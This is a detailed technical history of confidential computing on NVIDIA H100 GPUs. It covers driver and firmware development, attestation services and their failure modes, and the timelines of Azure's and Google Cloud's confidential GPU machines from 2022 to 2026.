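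Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in how the driver sends calls to the GPU System Processor. They intercepted these calls, decoded 1,588 types of command and examined the shared memory that carried them. The driver encrypted the contents of each command but left most of the information about it readable. An attacker could follow the status of calls, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder them by changing the markers that show the GPU's place in the queue. Neither would reveal a model's weights, but changing the markers could compromise the integrity of the calls. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the readable information as well.

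### Hardware in 2022, software in 2023

Every step depends on hardware that NVIDIA had to include in the chip and on code that it could write or improve later.

| Step | Hardware | Firmware and other software |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the mode and reset | Storage on the card for the setting | Host tool that changes the setting; firmware that wipes the GPU |
| Boot and measure | Private identity key; storage for 64 measurements | Signed firmware; code that produces the attestation report |
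| Block the host | PCIe and NVLink firewalls; circuit that hides registers | Firmware that configures them |
| Start the session | Processors that run the GPU's side of the exchange | Key-exchange code in both the firmware and the driver |
| Copy data | Copy engines with built-in encryption | Driver code that encrypts data on the CPU and manages bounce buffers |

According to the timeline in *The Developer's View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA began checking the authenticity of GPU firmware in 2018, encrypted it from 2019 and added a way to revoke old versions in 2020. NVIDIA therefore already knew much of what the H100 needed for a trustworthy boot. When it released its trial software, it listed what had been missing: new secure firmware and microcode (low-level instructions for the chip's processors), new paths through the CUDA driver, and procedures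 for checking attestation reports.

The driver was probably a large part of this work. Besides copying a customer's files to the GPU, a driver sends commands, receives error reports, wipes memory and moves data automatically between the CPU and GPU when a program runs short of space. Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of route between the virtual machine and the GPU, with different formats and methods of transfer. NVIDIA had to protect all of them, because one unprotected route could leak data even if the others were secure. It also wanted existing programs to run unchanged, so it had to add this protection without replacing the older software around the routes.

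The software was still unfinished in March 2023, about five months after the first H100s shipped. In a talk for developers that month, Nertney said NVIDIA would provide a program for checking attestation reports. He listed most of NVIDIA's mathematical libraries as working in confidential mode and cuSOLVER as still in progress. At the same conference, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud reported that Microsoft had changed how Linux finds and configures PCIe devices so that a confidential virtual machine on Azure could use a GPU. These changes were due to be included in Linux 6.3.

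Most of the missing parts were code, so NVIDIA could sell the H100 first and add them later. Someone who bought one in 2022 might have had to update the card's firmware, but would not have needed a new GPU.

### Early access in July 2023

NVIDIA released its first trial software in July 2023 with CUDA 12.2 Update 1 and driver version 535.86. The software supported one H100 per virtual machine. Customers could try it on their own servers or through LaunchPad, NVIDIA's service for testing its products online.

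The trial also included *nvTrust*, NVIDIA's public collection of code and documents. It contained tools for changing the GPU's mode, scripts for starting a confidential virtual machine, software for checking attestation reports, and the modified Linux code that NVIDIA had used in its own tests. NVIDIA advised users to test "only with synthetic data and non-proprietary AI models". A hospital following this advice could measure how fast its program ran, but only with made-up patient records and a public model.

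Dhanuskodi and colleagues gave two conditions for a full release. NVIDIA had to finish improving performance, and it wanted to allow enough "security soak time", a period of use and testing that might reveal flaws. This period is needed even if the code already works, because a bug in this driver could expose a customer's secrets with no visible sign of trouble.

NVIDIA's documents from 2023 are a poor guide to what the trial could do, because they often describe the planned product. Nertney's white paper covers machines with several GPUs and says that the software replaces its encryption keys automatically. The trial had neither feature, although the paper does warn that early releases might not support everything it describes.

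### General availability in February 2024

The first supported release came seven months after the trial. In release notes dated February 2024, NVIDIA (2024) wrote that the H100's confidential features had been "formally released", with CUDA 12.4 and driver version 550.54.15. NVIDIA calls this stage "general access".

The release was mainly a more dependable version of the trial. NVIDIA announced only two improvements, better performance and a driver that was harder to attack. It did not say how much faster the software was or which weaknesses it had fixed. Each virtual machine could still use only one GPU.

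Customers had to shut down the virtual machine and start it again to get new encryption keys. The longer a system uses the same key, the more encrypted data an attacker can collect. NVIDIA warned that a sophisticated attacker with access to the machine might record this data and try to break the encryption or the key. It told customers to read the research on heavily used keys and decide how much risk to accept.

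A copy engine could also run out of message numbers. Transfers would then fail, the application would crash, and the customer would have to restart the virtual machine. Nertney gives the theoretical limit as 2^96 − 1 messages per key, which would take more than two trillion years to reach even at a billion messages a second. NVIDIA nevertheless listed the problem as a known issue, perhaps because part of each number serves another purpose, leaving fewer values for counting. The restarts would have been inconvenient for a service that had to run for months, but they mattered little for a job that finished overnight.

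Other restrictions affected particular kinds of program:

- No more than 18 CUDA contexts could be open at once. A context is roughly one program's working session on the GPU, so a server running many small programs could reach the limit.
- Graphics programs did not work, and video at small resolutions could be slow.
- Developers could measure a program's performance but could not use cuda-gdb, NVIDIA's tool for finding errors in GPU code. Nertney had listed it as supported in March 2023.
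- NVIDIA's library for image and signal processing might not work, although Nertney had listed that as working too.

The library's problem came from pinned memory, which is main memory that the operating system keeps in one place so that a GPU can reach it directly. A confidential virtual machine does not allow this direct access. According to NVIDIA's 2023 documents, the driver would handle most requests for pinned memory by moving the data through bounce buffers, which would be slower. The release notes listed the functions that use pinned memory as unsupported and recommended NVIDIA's automatic memory system instead. Many AI programs would have been unaffected, but a company had to test its own to be sure.

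### Why two dates circulate

NVIDIA announced the release on 25 April 2024, about two months after the date on the release notes. It described the feature as "now generally available on CUDA 12.4" and did not mention the February date, so a reader who saw only the announcement would naturally think the software had just come out.

On 30 April, McDowell (2024), in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, told clients of the analyst firm NAND Research that NVIDIA had made the feature generally available "this week". McDowell also dated the start of the trial to August 2023, but NVIDIA's documents and its later account put it in July.

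February is the better date for measuring how long NVIDIA took to produce supported software. The H100 had by then been shipping for about 16 months. NVIDIA told the wider public in April, which may be when many potential customers first heard that they could use the feature for production. Using April as the software release date would wrongly attribute to NVIDIA two months of the time that clouds needed to launch their own machines.

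## Attestation services, 2023 to 2026

Even with the supported software of February 2024, customers renting an H100 had to check for themselves that confidential mode was on. This check requires signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU, and online services from several companies. Most of these services were in production before any cloud had a confidential H100 on general sale, so they probably did little to delay the first launches. They have caused more trouble since, because a routine update to firmware, drivers or an operating system can make a sound machine fail the check.

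### From the nonce to the key

Before a company releases the key to its encrypted model weights, it needs fresh evidence about the virtual machine that will receive the key. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security firm CENSUS, describes a full check that the firm built and ran on Google's H100 machines during their private preview.

The company first sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The signed evidence must include this number, so a dishonest host cannot reuse a report it saved when the machine was set up correctly.

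The virtual machine then creates a certificate for encrypted connections and requests a report from the CPU. On Intel processors, the TDX module produces the report, and a protected program outside the virtual machine signs it, turning it into what Intel calls a quote. The quote contains measurements of the TDX module, the virtual machine's firmware and the software that started up, plus 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set to any value. CENSUS used these bytes for the nonce and a fingerprint of the new certificate.

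The company checks that the quote's signature traces back to Intel, that the nonce is correct and that the measurements have the expected values. It then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the certificate matches the fingerprint in the quote. If it does, the company is connected to the virtual machine that the CPU measured.

Finding the expected values is the harder part. CENSUS could calculate some of the start-up measurements itself and reproduce the firmware's measurement with a tool from Google. But Intel offered no way to rebuild the TDX module and confirm its measurement, so CENSUS had to trust that value.

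Next, software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a second nonce and collects its report and certificates. Gu and colleagues traced a chain of five certificates, from NVIDIA's root certificate down to the one for the key that signs the report. The GPU derives this key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. Three of the certificates come from the driver, which an attacker might have altered, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy. It also checks NVIDIA's certificate status service for revoked certificates in the chain.

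The verifier then checks the report's signature and reads the driver and VBIOS versions from it. For each version, it downloads a signed file of reference measurements from NVIDIA and checks that file's certificates too. Finally, it compares the GPU's measurements with those in the files, and the GPU fails if any of them don't match.

Many verifiers return their result as a token, a signed record of what they checked and found. A token does not always mean that the machine passed. By default, Intel's verifier issues one even if the machine breaks the customer's rules, so the customer has to check it for broken rules (Intel, 2025). In April 2024 Intel added an option to withhold the token in those cases.

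NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how to release the key automatically. A program in the virtual machine sends the evidence to a key broker, the server that controls access to the company's keys, and the broker forwards it to a verifier. If the evidence passes, the program gets a token and uses it to request the key. The broker delivers the key into the virtual machine's protected memory, where the model can be decrypted.

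Anyone who can log in to the virtual machine may then be able to read the key. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that this can include administrators of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing applications across many servers. Their design releases keys only to a particular program that has passed a further check.

### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

A valid GPU report proves that an H100 somewhere is in confidential mode, but not that it is attached to the company's virtual machine. The nonce does not prove this either, because a dishonest host could forward it to a genuine GPU in another server and return that GPU's answer. *PRA-TLS* (2026) calls this a relay attack. If it succeeds, the company may release its key to a machine whose GPU has confidential mode off, and the host can then read the weights from the GPU's memory.

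The driver is the main defense against a substituted GPU report. It exchanges encryption keys with the attached GPU and supplies the evidence for attestation, and an honest driver would not present another GPU's report as the attached GPU's. But CENSUS points out that the GPU's report does not verify the driver. The company needs evidence about the driver from the CPU's side, so the CPU check comes first. For the same reason, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends Secure Boot, which lets the virtual machine load only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor.

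In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.Fail, an attack that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), they extracted secret keys from machines with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from some fully updated machines. An attacker with such an attestation key can sign a false CPU report. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's GPU reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could use a valid one from their own GPU. The combined evidence passed even though the AI program had no protection. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud operator has.

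The company can link the two reports more closely. CENSUS did so by requiring the GPU's result to come from the server whose certificate was in the CPU's quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that collects the GPU report first and embeds it in the part of the quote that the virtual machine can fill. That part is too small for a whole report, so it presumably holds a fingerprint of the report. Neither method would stop an attacker who has the CPU's signing key, because that attacker can write anything into the quote.

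In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) try to limit physical attacks by having the customer check where the machine is. They link the CPU's report to evidence from the cloud provider that the machine is in a trusted data center. This could expose an attacker who runs a server at home, but the customer still has to trust the provider's staff not to attack the hardware.

The industry is still working out a common format for combined results. In May 2026 employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA published a draft for Azure machines with TDX, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026). Under the draft, customers are to release secrets only if the verifier has established that the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs are all trusted and bound together. An optional field records whether they are bound as "true",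 "false" or "unknown".

### When each service was ready

| Service | What it does | Ready for production |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Attestation | Verifies Azure's confidential virtual machines | February 2021; October 2022 for checks that customers run on SEV-SNP machines |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | Verifies GPUs online | July 2023 for the H100 |
| NVIDIA reference measurement service | Supplies approved measurements | Probably July 2023, when the remote service needed it |
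| NVIDIA local verifier | Verifies a GPU from inside the virtual machine | Trial in July 2023; supported H100 software in February 2024 |
| Intel Trust Authority | Verifies CPUs, and GPUs with NVIDIA's help | September 2023 for Intel CPUs; September 2024 for the H100 |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Verifies Google's confidential machines | October 2024 for virtual machines with plain SEV |

NVIDIA's remote attestation service became generally available on 29 July 2023, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, about seven months before the H100's confidential software did. NVIDIA added stable support for checking several GPUs together in October 2024 and support for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, in January 2025.

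Microsoft launched Azure's attestation service before NVIDIA announced the H100 (Microsoft, 2021). It made customer-run checks of SEV-SNP machines generally available on 12 October 2022, almost two years before its confidential H100 machines. The service also checks each confidential virtual machine automatically as it starts. For the H100 machines, Microsoft describes the service as assessing the virtual machine, so customers presumably need NVIDIA's tools to check the GPU.

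Intel's attestation service verifies the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and puts both results in one token (Intel, 2026). If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can now run a local GPU verifier instead, but that verifier still relies on NVIDIA for reference measurements and revocation checks.

Google's customers had to assemble the most themselves. *Announcing new Confidential Computing updates for even more hardware security options* (Young and Lugani, 2024) announced that Google's service was open to virtual machines with plain SEV and directed TDX customers to Intel's service or their own verifier. Google's H100 machine uses TDX, and CENSUS found in April 2025 that compatibility problems prevented Intel's combined CPU and GPU check from working on it. The firm ran the two checks separately and wrote the code to join them. Google now lists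 TDX among the technologies its service supports, but its guide for ordinary confidential virtual machines still restricts the service to plain SEV.

### When a cloud checks its own machines

A customer who uses Google's service has to trust Google to act honestly when it collects the chip makers' certificates, chooses the reference measurements and rules, and issues the verdict. With plain SEV, Google also controls the evidence, which comes from a software-based security module it manages. The check could still reveal a mistake or an intruder in one part of Google's systems, but it offers little protection against a provider that wants to deceive its customers. With SEV-SNP or TDX, the evidence comes from the processor, and the customer can have someone else check it.

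Kolga and Lo (2025), in *Innovate with Confidential Computing*, acknowledge that customers in regulated industries may need a verifier independent of the cloud, and offer Intel's service as one. IT Brew's *Intel rolls out security attestation feature for sensitive environments* (2023) reported that Intel promoted this independence when it launched the service. In June 2025 Intel made the service free for customers of Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud.

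Customers who use an outside verifier still rely partly on the cloud provider. Since June 2025, Intel has been able to get reference measurements for the firmware of Google's TDX machines directly from Google. This saves customers work, but Google still decides which firmware is correct. Google has signed these measurements since October 2024, so customers can confirm that they came from Google.

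A company can also check the CPU itself using certificates and revocation lists that Intel publishes, as CENSUS did. It then doesn't need to trust a verification service, but it must still trust Intel as the maker of the chip. It must also trust NVIDIA as the maker of the GPU, even if it uses the local verifier.

### Why each release needs new measurements

Even a small change to the firmware produces a different measurement, so NVIDIA has to publish a new reference file with every driver or VBIOS release.

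Intel's documentation includes a sample result for a Blackwell GPU with driver 590.48.01 and VBIOS 97.00.D9.00.35. The verifier fetched one file for the driver and another for the VBIOS, then confirmed that their signatures and versions were correct and that the files did not conflict. The files' certificates expire in late 2027, so NVIDIA may have to reissue files even for machines that have not changed.

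NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential mode, with the status of each reference file. It also notes that firmware 1.6.0 for Hopper servers with eight GPUs might cause a GPU to lose its connection during start-up in Protected PCIe, a mode that encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but not between the GPUs. NVIDIA told operators to use version 1.7.0 instead.

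If an operator installs 1.7.0 and this changes the VBIOS, the GPUs produce new measurements, which pass only if NVIDIA has published the new reference file. A customer whose rules name the old VBIOS version also has to change them, or the key broker will reject the updated server. NVIDIA does not support downgrading from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, so an operator who finds a reference file missing after updating to 1.8.0 has to wait for NVIDIA to supply it.

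A machine's attestation result can also change even if the machine stays the same. NVIDIA marks reference files for pre-release drivers with a "certificate hold". Its remote attestation service accepted these files until 5 December 2024, when it began to reject them unless the customer had opted in. A test machine could therefore have passed one day and failed the next with the same driver.

Customers also have to update their checking software. A driver release in August 2025 required version 2.5.0 or later of the local verifier. That month NVIDIA also changed how programs identify themselves to its remote service, and the change was incompatible with older software. NVIDIA had announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August. Intel's guide from June 2026 suggests that requests without a key may still work, but with no guarantee of service.

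### Breakages after launch

On 14 July 2025, Google Cloud reported a loss of remote attestation on machines running either of two versions of Linux, Ubuntu 25.04 and SLES 15 SP7. The notice came 24 days after the problem began and 17 days before Google made its H100 machine generally available. A model that was already running could have continued. But if its virtual machine had restarted and needed the key again, the key broker would not have released it, and the model would have stayed encrypted until the company switched to an older operating system.

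On 27 October that year, Google warned that a firmware update had caused SEV-SNP machines to produce attestation reports in version 4 of AMD's format, and that software designed for version 3 might fail to read them. Users of one common software library could install a newer release, but companies that had written their own software had to adapt it to AMD's specification.

Google also lists a known fault in GPU attestation, in which one of the GPU's measurements may not match its reference value. To clear the fault, the customer has to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, because restarting from inside the machine does not help. Altered firmware could cause the same kind of mismatch, so customers who frequently see the fault may start to ignore a real warning.

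Google's release notes link to three security bulletins from this period, on AMD's Zen 5 server processors (October 2025), TDX firmware (February 2026) and SEV-SNP machines (April 2026). Only the TDX flaw could directly affect Google's H100 machine, which has an Intel processor. Google was still working on the fix when it announced the flaw.

### How a firmware fix changes the customer's policy

A key broker gives a machine the key only if the machine meets every condition in a policy. Suppose the company's policy names the exact measurement of the current TDX module, and Google replaces the module to fix a flaw. The measurement changes, so the broker withholds the key from the repaired machine. To prevent this, the company has to obtain the new measurement, decide whether to trust it and add it to the policy before its virtual machine next starts.

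The company also has to remove the old measurement eventually, or a dishonest host could keep using the flawed module and still get the key. Removing it too early may lock the company out of servers that Google has not yet repaired. A company with highly sensitive data might accept that interruption, while one running a live service might tolerate the flaw for a few weeks.

Since November 2023, Intel's attestation service has let customers write less rigid policies, with conditions on the date of a machine's firmware level or on the security advisories that apply to it. Intel offers these options because hardware owners install updates on different schedules. A customer can, for example, accept any machine updated since a certain date without listing every measurement.

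Attestation still depends on the cloud provider to install firmware updates. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* gives customers a firmware date for the machine, but does not guarantee that Google's servers match Intel's latest reference values. A policy that requires those values could therefore reject a machine until Google updates it. On AMD servers, Google warns that the security processor's firmware can be updated at any time, so a customer may learn of an update only when attestation fails.

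## Azure: preview in November 2023, general availability in September 2024

Azure had more than attestation ready early. When Microsoft made the H100 confidential virtual machine generally available on 24 September 2024, it had been selling other confidential virtual machines for more than two years and renting out a non-confidential machine with the same GPU, processor type and memory for six months.

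### Confidential virtual machines on Hyper-V

Azure's SEV-SNP machines, the DCasv5 and ECasv5 series, became generally available on 19 July 2022, according to Bhatia (2022) in *Latest innovations in Azure confidential computing*. They use AMD's Milan processors. The H100 had not yet shipped, so Azure had CPU protection in production before there was a GPU to connect to it. By November 2023 the machines were on sale in 12 regions, and Bhatia (2023) wrote in *New innovations in confidential computing from Azure at Ignite 2023* that Azure charged nothing extra for confidential virtual machines.

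The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* describes two ways that Hyper-V, Azure's hypervisor, can run these machines. The customer's operating system can manage the protection itself, or it can leave part of it to a paravisor, a layer of software that runs inside the protected virtual machine but underneath the operating system. On AMD processors, the paravisor runs at the virtual machine's highest privilege level and the operating system runs at a lower one. The paravisor encrypts the memory before Linux starts, emulates some devices, and blocks interrupts that a malicious hypervisor might send at the wrong moment. Linux then needs fewer changes, but the customer has to trust the paravisor as well as the processor.

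Microsoft's antdl (2023) wrote in *Unlocking the potential of Privacy-Preserving AI with Azure Confidential Computing* that attaching a GPU to a confidential virtual machine required passthrough support in both Hyper-V and the Linux driver that handles PCIe devices on Hyper-V.

The Linux change concerned the small set of registers through which an operating system identifies and configures a device. On an ordinary virtual machine, when Linux tries to read one of these registers, the processor hands control to Hyper-V. Hyper-V then finds the instruction Linux was running in the virtual machine's memory, works out which register it refers to and returns the value. Microsoft's Kelley (2023) explained in *PCI*, a patch sent to Linux developers on 26 March, that this fails on a confidential machine because the host cannot read that memory. Kelley's code makes Linux call Hyper-V directly and pass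 it the register's address. The patch also removed a block that had stopped the PCIe driver from loading in confidential virtual machines.

Kelley's patch entered Linux 6.4, one version later than Microsoft and NVIDIA had expected that March. Azure's customers may not have had to wait for that version, because on 5 April Gardner (2023), in *Azure*, passed on Microsoft's request to add part of the work to the Ubuntu kernels made for Azure. Microsoft was therefore preparing customers' operating systems more than three months before NVIDIA released its trial software. Hyper-V's half of the change is closed source, so outsiders cannot tell when it was ready.

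The GPU machine also needed a newer processor, AMD's Genoa, the generation after Milan. Microsoft did not preview general-purpose confidential machines with Genoa until November 2024, two months after the GPU machine launched, so Azure's engineers had to get SEV-SNP working on a new processor generation as well as connect a GPU to it. This may have added to the delay, though Microsoft has not said so.

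### The ordinary H100 machines

| | ND H100 v5 | NC H100 v5 | NCC H100 v5 (confidential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs per machine | 8 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Processor | Intel Xeon, fourth generation | AMD Genoa | AMD Genoa |
| Preview announced | March 2023 | 15 November 2023 | 15 November 2023, by sign-up |
| Generally available | 7 August 2023 | 18 March 2024 | 24 September 2024 |

Azure announced the ND series in March 2023 for jobs that use from eight to thousands of GPUs, according to insideHPC's *Microsoft Introduces Generative AI VM on Azure* (2023). The series became generally available in two US regions in August, and Microsoft invited businesses to register interest in access in *Scale generative AI with new Azure AI infrastructure advancements and availability*.

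A confidential version of the ND machine was not realistic at that time because NVIDIA's trial software, and the supported release that followed in February 2024, allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. The delay between the ND launch and the confidential machine therefore reflects both the time needed to add confidentiality and the difference between two kinds of product.

The NC series is a much closer match to the confidential machine. In Microsoft's preview announcement, the smaller NC machine has one H100 NVL (a version of the H100 with 94 GB of memory), 40 virtual processors and 320 GiB of main memory, exactly the same as the confidential machine. Microsoft also announced both previews on the same day, at its Ignite conference, so the time each took to reach general availability can be compared. The ordinary machine took 124 days and the confidential one 314. The 190-day difference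 is the best available estimate of how much longer Azure customers waited for the confidential version.

### A preview by invitation

Although the two previews share a date, customers could use only the NC machines at that point, through a public preview in one US region. For the confidential machines, Microsoft only invited customers to sign up. NVIDIA wrote the same day that they would be "coming soon to private preview", so that preview had not yet begun.

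Microsoft's *How Azure is ensuring the future of GPUs is confidential*, an undated post about the preview, described Azure as the first and only cloud offering confidential virtual machines with H100s. This description was generous, because customers still had to apply to try them. The post also cautioned that new hardware takes time to mature and replace existing infrastructure, which is the closest Microsoft came to explaining the wait.

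On 21 February 2024, *Preview Confidential AI with Ubuntu Confidential VMs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs* (Loutfi, 2024) still invited readers to sign up for the preview. Ubuntu 22.04 was the only operating system that worked on the machines. NVIDIA released its first supported software that month, so for most of the preview Microsoft was no longer waiting for a production release from NVIDIA.

By 18 March, the ordinary NC machine was also generally available on Azure. Microsoft probably spent the remaining six months testing the whole system, fixing faults and preparing enough servers, but it has published no breakdown of that time. It kept up with NVIDIA's updates. Hande ran the tests published at launch with driver version 550.90.07, a later release in the same series as February's 550.54.15.

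### The machine

Azure offers the confidential machine in a single size. Microsoft's specification lists one H100 NVL, 40 Genoa cores, 320 GiB of main memory and an 800 GiB local disk. Customers who need two GPUs in one machine can rent the larger NC model, but that model is not confidential. Customers cannot resize a confidential machine after creating it.

Azure does not support live migration for the machine, or updates that preserve its memory while the host is serviced. Maintenance can therefore require a restart, after which the customer must repeat the attestation check and reload the model. Under Microsoft's guide to confidential GPUs, customers are responsible for backup arrangements. A company that cannot tolerate an interruption would need at least a second machine, preferably in another region.

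To get that second machine, new customers may have to ask for a higher limit on the number of processor cores they can rent. The guide warns that such limits do not guarantee capacity.

Customers had few operating systems to choose from at launch. *Ubuntu powers Azure's confidential AI offering* (Jehudi, 2024) listed Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04, but Microsoft's guide names only 22.04, so a cautious customer would have chosen that version.

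### Which models fit in 94 GB

The limit of 47 billion parameters at 16-bit precision doubles to 94 billion at 8-bit precision, though the lower precision usually reduces accuracy slightly. Both limits assume that memory holds only the weights, but a language model also has to store intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversations it is handling.

CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5*, a price tracker's page for the machine, estimates that a model needs about 20% more memory than its weights alone. With that allowance, the practical limits are roughly 39 billion parameters at 16 bits and 78 billion at 8 bits. The table applies the same allowance to some of the models Microsoft recommended for the machine. Microsoft named model families but not sizes, so the table includes several sizes.

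| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, largest version | 1.6 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| Zephyr 7B | 7 billion | 17 GB | 8 GB |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 31 GB | 16 GB |
| MPT-30B | 30 billion | 72 GB | 36 GB |
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 96 GB (too large) | 48 GB |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 168 GB (too large) | 84 GB |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 432 GB (too large) | 216 GB (too large) |

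Every family on the list has a version that fits in the GPU's memory, most of them easily. The largest versions are harder to fit. Falcon 40B's weights take 80 GB at 16 bits, so the model would load, but the remaining 14 GB would let it serve only a few users at once.

Llama 2 70B fits only at 8 bits, and its weights leave 24 GB free. If its intermediate results stay at 16 bits, they take up about 0.33 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of the maximum 4,096 tokens. The machine could therefore handle at most about 17 such conversations at once, and fewer when other software is also using the memory.

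Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also stores a correction and several running averages for each one. The machine could therefore fully train a model of just under 6 billion parameters, not counting the memory for intermediate results. A company could still adapt a larger model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, which needs less memory.

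Microsoft's description of the machine as suitable for small-to-medium models was therefore accurate. The largest open models of the day were too big for it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released two months before the launch, needs over 400 GB for its weights even at 8 bits. To run it confidentially, a company would have had to split it across at least five of these machines. They had no fast links between their GPUs and lacked Azure's accelerated networking, which gives a virtual machine direct access to the network card.

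### What customers did in the preview

Hande describes four uses that customers tried but gives no results for them. Customers transcribed audio with Whisper, looked for unusual behavior in video, and trained and ran the image generator Stable Diffusion on confidential car designs. The fourth use was a "clean room" meant to let a financial institution and its subsidiaries analyze their combined data, covering billions of transactions, without showing it to one another.

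The launch announcement also included endorsements from seven companies besides NVIDIA and AMD. Microsoft chose these endorsements, and several of the companies sell confidential computing software, so the endorsements are weak evidence of how well the machine worked. They do give some idea of how far each company had got with it.

OpenAI's head of security, Matthew Knight, said the company had worked with Azure to "validate and test" confidential use of its Whisper models. He did not say how much audio OpenAI processed, how fast the system ran or whether the company planned to use it for its own customers.

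Edgeless Systems, a German security company, reported the most finished work. It had added GPU support to Constellation, its software for running groups of confidential machines, and built a system for serving language models on top of it. Cyborg, which makes encrypted search software, had tried the preview but was waiting for general availability to launch a production service. The Royal Bank of Canada already used Azure's confidential computing in its own clean room and said it looked forward to adding the GPUs. F5 and ServiceNow wrote mainly about what the machines would let them do.

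Microsoft also used the confidential machines for a service of its own. By November 2024 it was previewing a transcription service that runs Whisper on them, so customers can have audio transcribed without renting a GPU themselves. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* describes how the customer's software encrypts the audio and sends it through Azure's ordinary load balancers, which have access to the sender's identity but not the audio's contents. A gateway inside a confidential machine receives the audio without the sender's identity. To get the decryption key, the gateway must present a token from Azure's attestation service proving that approved software is running. It then decrypts the audio, passes it to Whisper and encrypts the transcript before returning it.

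Microsoft warned that transcription would take longer than with its standard Whisper service. Customers also had to trust Microsoft's attestation service to verify Microsoft's own machines, unless they could check the evidence another way. Still, the transcription service made the protection available to companies that would not set up a confidential virtual machine.

### Regions and sizes by late 2026

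At launch the machine was available in East US 2 and West Europe, and Jehudi mentioned plans to expand. Two years later, in November 2026, CloudPrice listed only four regions, with a Linux price of $6.98 an hour in East US 2 and $7.89 in two others. Cloud Mercato, another price tracker, lists the new regions as Central US and South Central US. Such trackers can be out of date, but both list four regions.

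All the growth was in the United States, and West Europe remained the only region outside the country. The ordinary one-GPU machine is much more widely available. Cloud Mercato's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5 by Microsoft Azure* lists prices for it in ten regions that lack the confidential machine, including Germany, the United Kingdom, South Korea and India. A hospital that had to keep patient data in Germany could rent an ordinary H100 from Azure there, but not a confidential one that would hide the data from Azure.

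In March 2026, Microsoft's guide still listed the NCC H100 v5 as Azure's only confidential GPU machine, available in the same single size as at launch.

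## Google Cloud and other H100 providers, 2023 to 2026

Google Cloud made its confidential H100 machine generally available on 31 July 2025, ten months after Azure. Part of the delay came from Google's use of Intel processors in its H100 servers. The confidential version therefore needed Intel's TDX, which Google did not support for production until September 2024. Most of the other large providers do not seem to have offered NVIDIA's confidential mode on the H100. AWS relied on its own isolation system, while Oracle and IBM sold H100s and confidential virtual machines as separate products. Alibaba Cloud did combine a GPU with a confidential virtual machine, in Beijing.

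### A GPU machine tied to Intel

Google announced its ordinary H100 machines on 10 May 2023 (Kim and Kleban, 2023, *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI*). In August, it promised to make them generally available in September (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2023, *Expanding our AI-optimized infrastructure portfolio*). Each virtual machine had eight H100s, 2 TB of main memory and two fourth-generation Intel Xeon processors.

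The processor in a Google machine series determines which kind of confidential computing the series can offer, as Young and Lugani (2024), in *How Confidential Accelerators can boost AI workload security*, explained to customers. A confidential A3 therefore had to use TDX, but most of Google's experience was with AMD. Google Cloud gives these dates for its first machines with each kind of protection:

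| Protection | Processor | Preview | Generally available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Rome (second-generation EPYC) | 14 July 2020 | 1 December 2020 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Milan (third-generation EPYC) | 19 January 2024 | 18 June 2024 |
| Intel TDX | Sapphire Rapids (fourth-generation Xeon) | 28 March 2024 | 27 September 2024 |

In January 2023, Intel named Google as one of the first four clouds for TDX. Google took more than 14 months to release a preview and another six to reach general availability. Azure had started selling its complete confidential H100 machine three days earlier.

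An A3 with AMD processors could have launched about three months earlier, if everything else had taken the same time. Google's confidential machines had used plain SEV since 2020, but NVIDIA's H100 software required SEV-SNP, which Google made generally available almost two years after Azure did and only three months before TDX.

TDX also does not explain why the confidential A3 became generally available ten months after TDX did. Google has not explained the gap. It may have spent some of that time making a smaller machine, because the 2023 A3 had eight GPUs per virtual machine and NVIDIA's first supported software allowed only one. Attestation was also unfinished. In April 2025, the security firm CENSUS found that Intel's combined check of the CPU and GPU did not yet work on Google's machine.

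### Two dates for one preview

Google has given two starting dates for the preview of its confidential H100 machine, October 2024 and 25 April 2025. The October preview was almost certainly open only to customers Google had approved.

Lugani and Porter (2024) announced the machine on 10 April 2024 in *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* and promised a private preview later that year. In June, customers could only sign up for news about it. Google later noted in both of its 2024 posts that the machine was in preview as of October.

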